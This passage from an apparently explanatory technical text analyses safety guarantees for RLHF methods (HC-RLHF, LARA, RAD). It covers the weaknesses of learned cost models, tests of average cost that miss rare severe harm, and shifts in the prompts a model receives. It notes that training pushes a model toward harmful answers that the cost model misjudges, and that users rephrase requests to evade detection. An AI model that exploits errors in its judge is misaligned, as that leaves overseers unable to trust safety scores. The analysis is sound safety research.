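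LARA, the method from the Safe RLHF analysis above, leaves the language model unchanged. In its best-performing version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. LARA uses a small set of prompts to choose λ. Chittepu and colleagues prove that this λ is close to the ideal one with probability at least 1 − δ, but this doesn't certify that the resulting answers are safe. The theorem also needs an enormous amount of data. With scores between −1 and 1, λ at most 1, and HC-RLHF's penalty of 0.1 for departing from the starting model, bringing just one of the theorem's error terms below 1 would take more than 10⁶⁸ sampled answers per prompt.

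### A learned judge of harm

The safety test in HC-RLHF bounds the average score that the cost model would give to the candidate's answers, but it doesn't establish whether those answers are harmful. Bradley–Terry comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. The comparisons therefore can't determine which score counts as zero, and a limit of τ = 0 has no clear meaning until someone has checked the scores against answers that people consider acceptable.

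An experiment with RAD shows how lenient such a limit can be. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a cost model on BeaverTails, a public collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harm. Before any safety training, their starting model had an average cost of about 0, yet the cost model classed 45% of its answers as unsafe. That average is right at a limit of τ = 0, so a model with a slightly lower average cost could be certified with more than 40% of its answers classed as unsafe.

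HC-RLHF's own models were far better than this, with 97% to 99% of their answers classed as safe. But the Qwen2.5-3B model, at 97% to 98%, would still fail the 1% limit on harmful answers from the earlier examples. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, an exact binomial test of that limit allows at most 31 answers classed as unsafe, and this model would give about 80 or more. A company that wants to limit the share of harmful answers should test that share directly.

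The cost model can also score individual answers wrongly, and training makes these errors more likely to matter. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model in training and in the test. Training pushes the language model toward answers that the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful ones that it scores wrongly. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same effect for reward models, where scores keep rising while the actual quality of the answers falls. Testing on held-out prompts can't reveal this problem, because the same cost model scores the answers.

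In terms of harm rates,

true harm rate ≤ share of answers flagged as harmful + share that are harmful but not flagged.

The safety test can bound the first term on the right. If that bound is 0.8% and another 1% of answers are harmful without being flagged, the true rate could be 1.8%, which exceeds a limit of 1%. To avoid this problem, the company can have people rate the test answers. If they rate 299 answers and find them all harmless, the company can certify the 1% limit at δ = 0.05 without a cost model. Human ratings also contain errors, but the candidate has not been trained to exploit them.

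Replacing the judge with another language model can change the result. In the LARA experiments, a cost model scored the Llama model's answers as highly harmful without a safety penalty and much less harmful with λ = 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of answers to the same prompts changed little, even at λ = 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They may be right, but the cost model comes from the same research group as the BeaverTails data used in training, so the two may share errors. The experiment had no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate.

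*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* concludes on theoretical grounds that a worst-case safety guarantee is impossible in many, if not most, reasonable settings where a system learns its reward function and then optimizes it. The result covers many techniques, and the paper presents it as only weak evidence that today's basic alignment methods are too immature for high-stakes use.

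Weaker guarantees are still possible. POSTPI, an algorithm by Tse and colleagues, also learns only from preference data, but it guarantees against returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward, even though nobody observes that reward. This guarantee is of little use if the initial policy is unsafe. The experiments also used simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium instead of language models.

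### Average cost and rare severe harm

Even with a perfect cost model, a test of average cost can pass a chatbot that occasionally gives very costly answers. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 100. The average is −3.95, and with 4,000 test answers the upper bound would be about −3.7, so the chatbot easily passes at τ = 0. HC-RLHF's training would discourage such a model, because the rare high costs raise the standard deviation to about 10 and the pessimistic estimate to about 1.3, but the guarantee comes from the test rather than the training.

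RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance) compares whole distributions of costs. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the starting model to exceed *any* level of cost, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. To measure progress towards this, RAD sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It then averages how much lower the new model's cost is at each rank, counting a rank as zero if the cost isn't lower. Training requires this average to be at least κ, which was 10 in the experiments. The user can give more weight to the highest costs, for instance by counting only the worst few percent of answers.

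With equal weights, a model can meet the requirement even if its worst extremes get worse. For example, a model that lowers the cost by 11 for 99% of ranks and raises it by 50 for the worst 1% scores 10.89, which meets the requirement. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if the gaps in the wrong direction vanish, and they expect these gaps to approach zero as training proceeds.

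They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven RAD weightings, three times each. Safe RLHF produced answers classed as safe 93% of the time. The RAD version that counted only the worst answers reached 97%, though the reward model scored it lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF. Four other versions reached 94% to 96%. The version with equal weights reached 92%, and one that focused on a single rank reached 88%, so comparing distributions was not enough by itself to beat Safe RLHF's limit on the average.

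RAD has no safety test on held-out data and no option to abstain, so it offers no certificate. A developer could add one for severe harm by having raters mark whether each test answer is severely harmful. If none of 4,000 answers is, the exact binomial bound puts the rate below about 0.06% at δ = 0.1, which still allows almost 600 severely harmful answers per million.

### When the prompts change

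Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use. They expect this assumption to fail in practice, because harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Suppose that 5% of the company's test prompts are attempts to provoke harmful answers, and that the chatbot answers 10% of these harmfully but only 0.2% of ordinary prompts. Its overall harm rate is 0.69%, within the 1% limit. If such attempts rise to 15% of all prompts, the rate becomes 1.67%, even though the chatbot has not changed. The rate crosses the limit when attempts reach about 8% of prompts.

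The company can handle this kind of shift if it can predict it. The harm rate within each group of prompts stays the same and only the proportions change, so the company can weight each group's test results by the proportion it expects in use. If it knows only a range for the proportions, it can test against the worst case in that range. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues studied shifts between groups of people in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). According to the summary of this line of work in Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a classifier can learn from one city's data and still be fair in another city with different demographics. The summary also lists later algorithms for environments that keep changing and for training data that an attacker has corrupted.

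More recently, Prinster and colleagues addressed the shift that a new policy causes by acting differently from the old one. Earlier conformal methods gave guarantees for any policy fixed in advance, but the guarantees no longer held if the developer used those methods to choose the policy. Conformal policy control accounts for that choice, but it assumes that the environment stays the same. This assumption fails if users respond to a new chatbot with new kinds of attack, because the prompts then change too.

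Reweighting the test data doesn't help against an attack that is absent from it, because there are no results to give more weight to. Resampling doesn't help either, because every resample contains only the original prompts. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that LARA's users could resample the calibration prompts many times and choose a cautious value of λ from the results, in case the prompts in use are different. This only allows for an unlucky draw of calibration prompts.

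Testing a model on unfamiliar prompts can expose weaknesses, but a good result doesn't extend the certificate to prompts from another source. The RAD experiments used GPT-4o-mini to compare models' answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Against Safe RLHF, the version of RAD that counted only the worst answers won 29% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. Across three training runs, the standard deviations were about eight percentage points for wins and seven for losses. The version with equal weights lost slightly more often than it won.

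### A developer's decision not to release

A company can also hold back a model without such a formal test, for example because its own trials revealed dangerous behavior. For the public, the result resembles an abstention, since the company doesn't release the new model and the earlier ones remain. But the company is acting on signs that the model is unsafe, while a Seldonian algorithm abstains whenever the evidence of safety is too weak, even if no dangerous behavior has appeared. Unless the company publishes an error probability for its decisions, outsiders can't tell how often its process would release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one.
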